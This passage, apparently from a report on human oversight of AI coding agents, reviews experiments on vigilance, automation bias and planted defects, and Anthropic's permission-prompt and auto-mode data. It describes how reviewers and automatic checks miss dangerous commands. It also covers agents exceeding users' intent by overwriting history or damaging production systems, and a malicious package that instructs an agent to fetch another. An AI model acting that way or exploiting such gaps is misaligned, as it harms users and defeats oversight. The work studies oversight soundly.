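| Brain waves, from electrodes on the scalp (EEG) | Stronger theta waves and weaker alpha waves, so a higher theta/alpha ratio | Muscle and eye movements, electrical noise, drowsiness |
| Heartbeat | More even gaps between beats | Stress, movement, breathing |
| Skin conductance | More sweat, so the skin conducts electricity better | Surprise, emotion, heat |
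| Length of each look | Eyes rest longer on one spot | Dense text or diagrams |
| Blinking | Fewer blinks when reading a screen, but more in some listening or physical tasks | The type of task, dry eyes |
| Pupil size | Wider pupils | Brightness of the screen or room |

If an agent tells the invoice developer that it has deleted a folder, her skin conductance will probably jump before she has thought about it. If she then switches from a dark code editor to a bright web page, her pupils will shrink even if the page is hard to understand. Researchers can reduce these problems by controlling the lighting, measuring each person at rest first, and filtering out blinks and muscle movements, which is easier in a laboratory than in an office.

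Burelli, Calefato and colleagues, in *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception*, recorded all of these signals except pupil size. Sixty computer science students in Bari and Copenhagen did two 20-minute Java tasks, one with ChatGPT and one without. The tasks were to connect a phone to Wi-Fi or mobile data and to build a simple online shop. The instructions were mostly diagrams, so that students couldn't paste them straight into ChatGPT. Only the 34 students in Bari wore the wristband that measured heartbeat and skin conductance.

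The researchers expected AI to take over some of the thinking, and a few of the signals were consistent with this. Students using AI had a lower theta/alpha ratio in the first task and blinked more in the second, both signs of lower mental engagement. Heartbeat and skin conductance didn't distinguish working with AI from working without it. An experiment with planted errors, covered in the next section, found no clear differences in heart or gaze data either.

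This is fairly weak evidence of a general effect. The researchers tested ten measurements, and only two differed, each in only one of the two tasks. Within each task, half the students had AI and half didn't, so those comparisons are between different people and lose the main advantage of having everyone try both conditions.

Students' skin conductance was related to their performance when they worked alone, but not when they had AI. A wristband trained before AI assistants became common to recognize struggling programmers might therefore give misleading readings today. Of the six NASA-TLX scales, only physical demand showed the same pattern. This is surprising for a programming task, and the result needs to be replicated before anyone draws strong conclusions from it.

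Burelli and colleagues and the experiment with the buzzer gave students different tasks, so their results need not conflict, even though one found signs of less mental work with AI and the other found signs of more. Students who had to write a program could hand part of the work to ChatGPT, while students who had to understand a finished program still had to understand it and had the chatbot's explanation to read as well. Overseeing an agent involves both changes, because the agent takes over the writing and leaves the person with more to read.

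Lower engagement isn't necessarily good for oversight, because a brain signal that shows it could come from someone who has an easy job or from someone who has stopped checking. Burelli and colleagues also describe an eye-tracking study by Tang and colleagues (2024) in which people validated AI-written code. Those who knew where the code came from performed better but had a higher workload. A company that hid the code's source to minimize workload might therefore have made performance worse.

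Sensors seem practical outside the laboratory. In a 2025 study that Burelli and colleagues cite, professional developers wore wristbands during a normal working day. Their ratings of mental load rose with skin conductance and, more strongly, with skin temperature. Wristband data could help researchers find the demanding parts of a long day with an agent, although they would still have to ask the developer what was happening at those times.

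### Can AI predict the ratings?

Asking people to rate their mental effort is slow and expensive, so Kuo and colleagues tried to predict NASA-TLX scores with AI. They recruited 162 people for three tasks: writing an email from information in an attachment, buying things from an online shop, and solving a mystery with a chatbot. Each person did one of these tasks in an ordinary version and two harder ones. One harder version made the task itself more complex, and the other made the information harder to read, with long, unbroken text in the email attachment or item names that appeared only when the mouse was over a picture.

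An AI agent then rated the same tasks. Its scores correlated best with people's average scores when the researchers told it to imagine being a human and had it carry out the task first. The correlation reached 0.834, where 1 would be a perfect match.

That figure is less impressive than it looks. The researchers calculated it across all six scales at once, so an agent could earn part of it just by knowing that shopping online isn't physically demanding. The agent's overall scores were often far from people's. These are the averages for the ordinary version of each task, converted to a scale of 0 to 100:

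| Task | People | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Writing an email | 48 | 10 |
| Solving a mystery with a chatbot | 46 | 17 |
| Shopping online | 20 | 20 |

People found the email task the most demanding and the shopping task by far the easiest. The agent ranked the three tasks in the opposite order. Different people did each task, so the human ranking isn't exact, but the 28-point gap between email and shopping is hard to attribute to that alone.

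Kuo and colleagues show that a simple correction brings the agent's scores closer to people's. However, they fitted the correction separately for each task and tested it on the same scores they used to fit it. Correcting the scores for a new task would first require ratings from people, which the forecast was meant to make unnecessary.

The agent was more reliable when comparing a harder version of a task with the ordinary one than when comparing the two harder versions with each other. In the second comparison, it disagreed with people in two of the three tasks. In the online shop, people found poor presentation more demanding than a more complex purchase, while the agent judged the complex purchase more demanding. One reason may be that its written explanations didn't mention the hidden item names. In the email task, people rated one harder version only marginally above the other. Two other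 language models also reversed people's ranking there, so the reversal isn't specific to one model.

A team designing an agent could use such forecasts as a quick first check on whether a new permission prompt is more tiring than the old one. They are much less useful for choosing between two new designs. Even a perfect forecast would only predict people's questionnaire answers. If the students with the chatbot really were working harder without noticing, the forecast would not reflect the extra work either.

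## Experiments that plant errors and count what people miss

Planting errors can directly test whether an overseer would notice a fault, which none of these workload measures shows. Researchers have run experiments of this kind since the 1940s, when the task was to look for signals on a radar screen. The older results help explain what happens when developers check an AI agent's work.

### Losing watchfulness

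During the Second World War, British aircrews watching radar for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay missed more signals as a patrol went on, despite extensive training and obvious reasons to concentrate. The Royal Air Force asked for research on the problem, and in 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published results from a laboratory version called the Clock Test. People watched a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and reported the rare occasions when it jumped twice its usual distance. According to the book chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*, their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then declined more gradually.

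Later researchers found the same decline in many other tasks and named it the vigilance decrement. It is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15. If approving an agent's commands works the same way, a developer who does it all morning is past the steepest part of the decline soon after she starts.

People who report fewer signals haven't necessarily become worse at recognizing them. The d′ measure described earlier shows how well a person tells faulty items from sound ones. A second measure from signal detection theory shows how much evidence they need before they object:

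threshold = −[z(detection rate) + z(false rejection rate)] ÷ 2

Suppose an overseer rejects 84% of bad commands and 16% of sound ones. Her d′ is about 2 and her threshold is 0, so she favors neither approving nor rejecting. An hour later, she rejects 50% of bad commands and 2% of sound ones. Her d′ is still about 2, but her threshold has risen to about 1. She can tell bad commands from sound ones as well as before, but she now misses half of the bad ones because she needs stronger evidence to reject a command.

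The chapter attributes much of the vigilance decrement to a rising threshold, perhaps because people learn how rare the signals are. d′ itself seems to fall mainly in very demanding tasks, where signals are hard to distinguish, events come quickly, or people have to compare what they see with something in memory. Reviewing an agent's commands may be one of these tasks, because the overseer has to remember what the agent is meant to be doing.

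People also miss more signals, and their performance declines more steeply, when the harmless events between signals come faster, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. An agent that asks permission for every trivial command may therefore make a dangerous command harder to catch, as well as taking up time. An interaction count would include the extra prompts but not any resulting increase in missed dangerous commands.

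The 15-minute figure is only a rough guide to overseeing agents. In experiments where people watched 6 to 36 sources at once, performance fell little or not at all over several hours, although they missed signals throughout. Reading commands also involves more than watching a dial.

### The rare-target effect

People also miss things more often when those things are rare. Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this in 2005 with visual searches, in which people look for a target among other objects. According to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), which summarizes the research since then, making targets rarer can raise the share that people miss from 10% to 30% or 40%. Targets typically appear in half of the images in laboratory experiments, but in well below 1% of cases in cancer screening and airport baggage checks.

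One leading explanation involves two thresholds, which are how much evidence a person needs before calling something a target and how long they search before giving up. As targets become rarer, people demand more evidence, so they miss more targets but raise fewer false alarms. Their ability to tell targets from other objects changes much less. Similarly, an overseer who has read 200 harmless commands might need command 201 to look more alarming before she objects.

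Radiologists and airport screeners, like novices, miss targets more often when targets are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* adds that drivers are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards are rare. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analyzed millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a phone game about checking luggage, and found that players were very poor at detecting the rarest items.

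Feedback can make the effect stronger. When people learn after each image whether they were right, they mostly learn that "nothing there" was the correct answer, which encourages them to keep saying it. In recent experiments on road hazards and abnormal blood cells, rare targets raised people's thresholds for reporting a target only when they received feedback. Overseers are rarely told whether each approval was right, but seeing the agent's work keep running and pass its tests could have a similar effect. Nobody seems to have tested this with people overseeing agents.

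Some misses in laboratory experiments are hasty key presses, which people catch when they can correct their last answer. An overseer who hastily approves deleting a folder may not be able to undo it.

### When the automation usually notices first

People in Mackworth's experiment had no help, but an overseer often has an automated system that is usually right, such as a test suite or the agent's own report that everything works. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested how such help affects people's own checking. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, gives the fullest account of the numbers.

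Eighty students worked on a simplified flight simulator. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and had to press the correct button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half also had a computerized aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters said the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

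The session included 100 events. The aid stayed silent about six of them and gave a wrong instruction in another six.

| Average per person | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed when the aid was silent (out of 6) | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed (out of 6) | 3.92 | No instructions given |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

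Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not flag, while those without it missed only 3% of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time. Nearly a quarter followed all six wrong instructions, and only one person followed none.

The aid still improved their total score. They did about 13 percentage points better than students without the aid on each ordinary event, and 52 points worse on each event where the aid failed. One failure therefore canceled the benefit from about four ordinary events. The higher total would be misleading in work where a missed fault does much more harm than a routine mistake.

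The two groups also found the experiment equally difficult and reported equal effort. They did about equally well on the joystick task, so the aid didn't free up enough attention to improve it. Measuring only workload would have shown no difference between the groups, although one group missed over ten times as many of the unannounced events as the other.

The students went along with most of the aid's planted errors even though they underestimated its reliability. They guessed that it was right about 82% of the time, when it was right about 94% of the time both in announcing events and in giving instructions. Students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility tended to make more errors of both kinds.

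Experienced pilots made a similar mistake in a simulator trial described in Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), when the computer falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded them that they could check five other indicators, but nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. Afterwards, they wrote on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. A survey about how they respond to warnings would therefore have made them seem much less likely to make this mistake.

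### Reminders and second reviewers

Two obvious remedies are to remind people to check and to have a second person look. Skitka tested both with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Half of the students got the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid.

Neither remedy reduced errors. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six events the aid didn't announce and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. The second person was also solving multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. An undistracted partner might have helped more, but a colleague who reviews an agent's code usually has other work too.

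Students who learned specifically how people over-rely on automation followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Telling students that they must verify each instruction had no clear effect. Even the more specific training didn't help them notice events that the aid didn't flag, which suggests that it is easier to make people question bad advice than to make them look for problems nobody has mentioned.

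Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed this research and explained over-reliance in terms of attention. People become complacent when their manual tasks compete with monitoring the automation. The students had to keep moving the joystick. Similarly, the developer in the invoice example has a bug report to work on, and freeing her time for such work is one of the main reasons to use an agent.

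### Where checking an agent's code breaks down

Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment, cited earlier for its comparison of time spent on caught and missed defects, also traced what people did before they missed one. The 36 participants each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a silent defect that the required checks didn't catch, and in two it had a visible defect that made the checks fail. The instructions explained that passing the checks didn't guarantee that the code met every requirement.

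One task was to add up customers' bills, and the silent defect made the program ignore refunds. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing with a canceled charge would reveal this. But anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would see that the total wasn't zero.

The experiment produced 71 usable cases with a silent defect. Participants fixed 28 of them, or 39%.

| How the case ended | Cases |
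|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a relevant requirement, but not in a way that could reveal the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed it after a relevant test or question | 26 |
| Fixed it another way | 2 |

In 65 of the 71 cases (92%), people did something beyond the required checks, which a log would record as extra effort to verify the code. They checked something relevant to the task's particular risks in only 40 cases. Those checks produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases, and people recognized the defect in 30 and fixed it in 26. The other two fixes came from less targeted checking, including reading and editing the code directly.

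In more than half of the 43 failures, participants ended with general checks. Some asked the agent to check its own code or handle "edge cases", unusual inputs that programs often get wrong. This can work, but it leaves the person without an independent idea of what might fail. By contrast, one participant noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the program treated capital and lowercase letters alike. They tested this themselves and found the defect.

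The number of checks a person makes is a poor measure of how good those checks are unless researchers also record what each one could have revealed. Someone could send the agent several messages and run the code repeatedly without looking for the problem that mattered, when a single well-chosen test could have found it.

After the first round of three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. In the second round of three, they fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%. They made extra checks about equally often in both rounds (about 92% and 91%), but they recognized 54% of the defects in the second round, compared with 31% in the first.

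The feedback may have taught participants to check better, but practice or realizing what the experiment was about could also explain some of the improvement. One participant said the results had made them think "there might be a trap in the questions". In ordinary work, few people are told within an hour which defects they missed.

Programming skill helped as well. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39%, and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures are uncertain. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. Less skilled participants weren't correspondingly less confident.

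### What distinguished caught defects from missed ones

People had little sense of when they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't. Seeing their results between rounds didn't make them significantly better at judging their own work.

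Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked was more useful. They rated their thoroughness 4.14 on average when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. As with workload scores, the ratings were informative mainly when Dissanayake and colleagues compared ratings from the same person. Participants gave these ratings after finishing, so finding a defect may have made them feel thorough.

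Time was a better sign of whether people had caught the defect. They took nearly twice as long when they caught it, and they spent a larger share of that time not typing. They probably used those pauses to read the code, go back to the requirements and think about what could go wrong. Keystrokes per minute, deletions and the distance the cursor traveled didn't distinguish success from failure.

But longer times indicate better checking only when the tasks are similar. The averages for individual tasks don't follow the same pattern:

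| Task | Average minutes | Defects fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up bills | 6.1 | 75% |
| Ordering a waiting list | 6.4 | 45% |
| Recording attendance | 7.3 | 25% |
| Tracking equipment | 7.9 | 33% |
| Merging class times | 8.7 | 8% |
| Combining tags | 10.1 | 50% |

People spent the least time on the billing task and fixed the most defects there. In the class-times task, only one of 12 people fixed the defect, which merged two classes when one ended just as the next began. A manager who compared review times across projects could easily conclude that the people with the hardest code were checking it best.

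People's eyes paused on fewer points per minute when they fixed a defect than when they missed it, 147 compared with 167. But the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed the other paused on about seven more points per minute when they succeeded. The overall difference therefore reflected differences between people more than changes in how each person looked.

Heart and breathing data from a watch didn't reliably distinguish successful cases from failures, or correct code from defective code. Arousal declined gradually over the session, which suggests the watch mainly detected people settling in. Participants also filled in the NASA-TLX after every task, but the paper doesn't report the scores, which would have shown whether catching a defect felt like harder work than missing one.

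### A brief return to caution

Overall, participants showed no sign of being more careful with the next task after a visible failure. They fixed 39% of silent defects before they had seen a visible one and 40% afterwards.

The timing may have mattered, however. When the silent defect came immediately after the visible failure, people fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When they completed one task with correct code in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. One correct result may have been enough to restore their trust in the agent.

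That would fit the research on rare targets, in which recent experience shapes how much evidence people want. *Vigilance and Target Detection* also describes several studies in which people who had practiced with frequent signals did better later, even when signals became rare. But only six people had the correct task in between, and the tasks differed greatly in difficulty. The result remained statistically significant after an adjustment for difficulty, and Dissanayake and colleagues reasonably call it suggestive. A run of good work might make people less vigilant within minutes, or these six people could have done poorly for unrelated reasons.

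### One dangerous command among dozens

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code on several of its plans. In this mode, software reviews each action instead of asking the user to approve it, and blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with an experiment involving 1,053 paid professional testers.

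The testers did coding work in an environment created for the study. They knew it was an evaluation, but not which behavior it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command could not run.

Just 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command, and 910 approved it. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

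| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The table also shows how much a person would have added to the automatic check. Requiring both to approve each command would have blocked 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%). The check alone blocked 937 (89.0%), so having 1,053 people review one command each would have stopped six more.

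The testers contributed less than their overall detection rate would suggest. If they had been equally likely to catch any dangerous command, they would have blocked about 16 of the 116 that the check allowed. They blocked only 5% of those, compared with 15% of the commands the check caught. The commands that the check missed were apparently harder for people to catch too.

Using people as a backup would also make dangerous commands rarer in the prompts they see, because the software would already have removed most of them. The rare-target effect suggests that people would then miss an even larger share of the dangerous commands that remained.

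Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automatic check's performance stayed flat. This looks like a vigilance decrement, but there are other possible explanations.

One possible explanation is that the testers became more reluctant to object while their ability to recognize danger stayed the same. Testing this would require knowing how often they rejected harmless commands, which Anthropic doesn't report for this experiment. Suppose they rejected 3% of harmless commands early on and 0.5% later. Their d′, a measure of how well they could tell dangerous commands from harmless ones, would have been about 0.9 both times, and greater reluctance would account for the whole fall from 17% to 5% in the share of dangerous commands they rejected. If they had kept rejecting 3% of harmless commands, d′ would have dropped from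 about 0.9 to 0.2, which is close to being unable to tell the two apart.

The remedy depends on why people miss dangerous commands. People who have become reluctant to object might do better if dangerous prompts looked different from routine ones, or if they had seen a bad one recently. Those who can no longer judge the commands probably need a break or fewer prompts.

Another possible explanation is that the testers who saw the command late differed from those who saw it early. Anthropic doesn't say whether it assigned the timing at random. A tester who quickly approves everything may reach 50 prompts in a session where a careful one reaches 20. The late group would then contain more people who were careless from the start, and fatigue wouldn't explain all of the decline.

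### How far the result applies

The 13.6% catch rate is alarming, but it could be too low for real work. The testers had no files of their own to lose, so some may have recognized the dangerous command and approved it anyway because it would only delete a test environment. Those approvals count as misses. Asking each tester afterwards what they had just approved would have helped identify the ones who noticed the danger but didn't care.

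Other features of the study could push the figure the other way. The participants were paid professionals, and people tend to be more careful when they know someone is evaluating them. The dangerous command was also meant to be obvious, whereas a harmful command in real work may look much like the ones before it.

Anthropic was also using the study to support a change to its own product, but the gap between 13.6% and 89% is far too large to come from small choices in the analysis. The comparison leaves out how often the automatic check would have blocked harmless commands in the same sessions. This matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The company describes other tests and records from real use, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

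The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the case against constant approvals convincing in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's article. But he pointed out that the check still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of the claim that auto mode protects agents against malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files. He doubted that any version of the check could stop, for example, a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download a second, malicious package before running its tests.

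The experiment therefore gives good reason to doubt that a long series of permission prompts provides much protection. It is weaker evidence about people who approve only a few important actions, and it doesn't show how long the testers looked at each prompt. If those who blocked the command spent ten seconds on it and the others spent one, better oversight would at least be possible, and we would know how much extra time it takes.

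### Why the detection rates differ

The number of faults people catch varies widely between these experiments. It differs again in the permission-prompt experiment behind the earlier table of four outcomes.

| What people had to catch | How common it was | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Events the flight aid didn't announce | 6 of 100 events | 59% |
| Wrong instructions from the flight aid | 6 of 100 events | 35% |
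| Unsafe requests in a conventional permission prompt | Half of the requests | 45% |
| Silent defects in an agent's code | 2 of 6 tasks, plus 2 with visible defects | 39% |
| A dangerous command during coding work | 1 per session | 13.6% |

In the three experiments with AI agents, people caught a smaller share of the faults where faults were rarer. This fits the rare-target effect, but the tasks differ in so many other ways that it is weak evidence at most. For example, recognizing a dangerous command requires different knowledge from testing a billing program, and the testers saw the command while they were busy with something else.

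The flight experiment doesn't fit the pattern. The aid failed to announce an event only six times in 100, yet the students caught 59% of the events it missed. A gauge in its red zone is much easier to recognize than a missing refund. The students also had to respond to gauges throughout the session, so events were common even though the aid's failures were rare.

The experiments also differ in what counts as catching a fault. In the flight experiment, any response to an unannounced event counted, even the wrong one. In the coding experiment, people had to both find and fix the defect. If recognizing it had been enough, the rate would have been at least 42% instead of 39%, since people recognized the defect through relevant checks alone in 30 of the 71 cases.

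The coding experiment may also overstate how often people catch silent defects in everyday work. Two-thirds of the agent's first attempts were faulty, and half of those failed visibly, so participants had much more reason to suspect the agent than developers whose agent is usually right. On the other hand, developers know their own program better than a participant knows a 10-minute exercise, and they have to deal with any defects they miss.

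## Records of real use: approvals, acceptances and review time

A company that makes a coding agent can collect far more approvals than any experiment, but it rarely knows which were mistakes. Researchers who plant a dangerous command know that approving it is a mistake. The company's records show how often people approve actions and how they set up their tools, and screen recordings can show how people spend their time, but neither directly shows how well people check.

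### What people approve in Claude Code

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to the August 2026 article in which Anthropic also reported its experiment with 1,053 testers. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) put the figure at 93%. Users reject plans much more often, turning down 39% of those the agent shows them for approval.

Many users have also reduced the number of prompts they see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule by hand that lets certain shell commands run without approval. Some of these rules are very broad. A rule that allows any Python command, for example, allows practically everything, because a Python script can run other commands. 62% of users had at some point bypassed the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions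 started with the checks bypassed.

An approval rate of 97% is poor evidence that many people click through prompts by reflex, although they may well do so. Anthropic thinks the rate suggests that they do.

### Two overseers with the same accept rate

An accept rate depends on how many requests are dangerous and on both kinds of rejection, right and wrong:

accept rate = 1 − (dangerous share × detection rate + safe share × false rejection rate)

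Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 20 of them are dangerous. One overseer catches 90% of the dangerous requests and wrongly rejects 1.2% of the safe ones. Another catches 13.6% of the dangerous requests, the same share that Anthropic's testers caught, and wrongly rejects 2.8% of the safe ones.

| Out of 1,000 requests | Catches 90% | Catches 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests rejected | 18 | 2.7 |
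| Safe requests rejected | 11.8 | 27.4 |
| Dangerous requests approved | 2 | 17.3 |
| Accept rate | 97% | 97% |
| d′ (ability to tell dangerous from safe) | 3.5 | 0.8 |

The second overseer lets through more than eight times as many dangerous requests as the first, but their accept rates differ by no more than 0.05 percentage points.

The problem gets worse as dangerous requests become rarer. If 2% of requests are dangerous, an overseer who goes from catching none to catching all of them lowers the accept rate by two percentage points. If only one request in 1,000 is dangerous, the same improvement lowers it by a tenth of a point, and a slight change in how often people accept harmless requests would hide it.

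In this example, a perfect overseer would accept 98% of requests, so a 97% acceptance rate could mean that people were too cautious. That rate would prove that people were missing dangerous requests only if more than 3% of requests were dangerous, and Anthropic doesn't report what share were dangerous.

The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret. The rejection rate fell by more than half in five months, which could reflect growing carelessness, but the accept rate also depends on which requests people see and who still reviews them manually. Suppose someone rejects 30 of 1,000 requests, then writes a rule that automatically allows 500 harmless ones. If they judge the remaining 500 as before, they still reject 30, and their accept rate drops from 97% to 94%. The rate would rise if the agent learned to avoid commands people dislike, or if the people who reject the most were the first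 to stop using manual approval.

### Perhaps most approvals are right

Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If so, even a careful person should approve nearly all of them.

A very high approval rate is compatible with real checking. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a test of an automatic check on 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for the company's employees. The check evaluated every action it received and blocked 0.4% of them. Its approval rate of 99.6% was higher than that of human users, but the two rates aren't strictly comparable because the sample may include actions that a person would never have been asked to approve.

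In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026), an engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro, describes a prototype he built. It automatically approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person.

The 39% rejection rate for plans shows that users are willing to say no, but not that they read plans more carefully than commands. A plan contains more to disagree with, so people could read both with equal care and still reject plans far more often. The invoice developer might reject a plan because she wants a different page layout or has just remembered another requirement, but she would have few such reasons to reject a command to run the tests.

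The experiment with planted commands is much better evidence that people miss danger. The 97% figure adds little, because we would expect a similar figure even if people were checking well.

### When people stop approving each step

An accept rate covers only the requests that reach a person, and experienced users more often let the agent act without asking. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarizes a 2026 Anthropic report on how much freedom people give agents. New users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of work steps versus 5% for new users.

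Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. Beginners approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If that is right, counting approvals would make experienced users look less involved than they are.

The increase in automatic approval may have less flattering explanations. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the Greek Courier's partial reprint of the report, includes Anthropic's caution that Claude Code asked for manual approval by default. Some new users may not have changed the setting yet. People who found the agent unreliable may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session, leaving a more trusting group. And users may interrupt the agent to stop a deletion or just to add a forgotten detail, so a higher interruption rate doesn't show that they catch more of its mistakes.

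In the longest sessions, the time Claude Code worked before it stopped nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45, according to CFA UK's repost of the summary of *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*. Vorwerck adds that the agent works nine times longer between interruptions with automatic checks than under the previous default. That would be a large improvement if measured by the number of interactions, but it would reduce the total time people spend on oversight only if checking the additional finished work took less time than they had saved.

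Some people seem to choose deliberately which work to check closely. The Nuro engineer often runs three or four sessions at once with automatic checks, but when the agent reviews a colleague's code for him, he reads each review before it goes out. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, checks every action by hand when the agent works on live systems. He weighs the time saved against the mistakes the agent could make and "how catastrophic that would be". Vorwerck's article is a set of customer stories on the website for Anthropic's Claude, so it can't show how common this is, but it shows why a person with few approvals in the log isn't necessarily a careless overseer.

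### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also tried to compare manual and automatic approval by the harm each failed to prevent, which is a more relevant measure than the number of clicks. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts whose holders had agreed to let the company use their data. A language model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database.

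Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of flagged sessions with automatic checks. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't mean that one in 16 manually approved sessions does serious damage. They also depend on what the safety systems flag. Suppose there are 10,000 sessions of each kind, and 12 of each cause serious harm. If the systems flag 190 manual sessions, including all 12 harmful ones, the rate is 12/190, or 6.3%. If they flag 500 automatic sessions, also including all 12 harmful ones, the rate is 12/500, or 2.4%. These match the published percentages, even though the two modes are equally safe in this example. The systems might flag more automatic sessions if they often flagged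 ones in which the automatic check had already blocked the harmful action. Anthropic gives neither the number of flagged sessions nor the rules for flagging them, so the bias could also make the automatic mode look less safe than it is.

Manual and automatic sessions may differ in the kind of work too. Kunsman switches to manual approval for live systems, as Anthropic recommends for high-stakes changes, so manual sessions may include more opportunities for severe harm. But automatic sessions probably run longer, which gives the agent more time to do damage.

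It is also unclear how many of the harmful actions a person saw. If a session in manual mode had a rule allowing all Python commands, a destructive script could run without a prompt. Whoever wrote the rule would have made a bad decision, but they wouldn't have read and approved a dangerous command.

The comparison is consistent with the experiment and, unlike the experiment, covers real work. But too little is known about the selection to use the ratio between 6.3% and 2.4% as an estimate of how much safer automatic checks are.

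Anthropic's March tests suggest that people still have an advantage over an automatic check when judging their own requests, because they know what they meant. The check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. A request to "clean up the PR", for instance, doesn't clearly authorize an agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic said that switching to automatic checks was "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. The 52 cases came partly from sessions where an employee had refused the action, so they can't show how often people catch such actions overall.

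### How accept rate became a productivity measure

Accept rates became popular with code completion tools, which came before agents. GitHub Copilot originally suggested the next few lines of code in gray text, and the programmer pressed a key to accept them or kept typing to ignore them. In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) looked for a number in Copilot's logs that would show whether it was helping.

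Researchers at GitHub emailed a survey to 17,420 users and matched 2,047 responses to the users' activity. The survey had 12 statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot", and they averaged each person's answers into one productivity score. Of all the activity measures, the share of suggestions accepted correlated most strongly with this score, at 0.24.

The researchers had expected it to matter more whether accepted code lasted, reasoning that a suggestion someone accepts and later deletes has wasted their time twice. But the share of accepted suggestions still unchanged after ten minutes did not correlate with the productivity score. GitHub's *Research* (2022) explains that developers didn't much mind reworking a suggestion if it gave them a good starting point. On this view, accepting a suggestion means that the programmer finds it useful, which can be true even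 if the code has a bug.

Accept rate was therefore a sensible choice for a company that wanted an easy way to estimate whether users felt helped. It was still a weak indicator, since a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in people's scores. More importantly, Ziegler and colleagues validated it against users' opinions of their own productivity, not against measured output or the number of bugs people let through.

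They also warned against treating accept rate as the "singular and ultimate criterion of quality". If Copilot cut each suggestion in half and showed the halves one after the other, one acceptance would probably become two, with little or no benefit to the user. They recommended using accept rate for jobs like comparing small changes to the model.

Companies continued to use acceptance rates. *Experience with GitHub Copilot for Developer Productivity at Zoominfo* (Bakal, Dasdan and colleagues, 2025) evaluated Copilot at a business-data company with over 400 developers, using acceptance rates and satisfaction surveys. Developers accepted 33% of suggestions but only 20% of suggested lines, presumably because they accepted short suggestions more often than long ones. A manager could use either rate to describe the same behavior.

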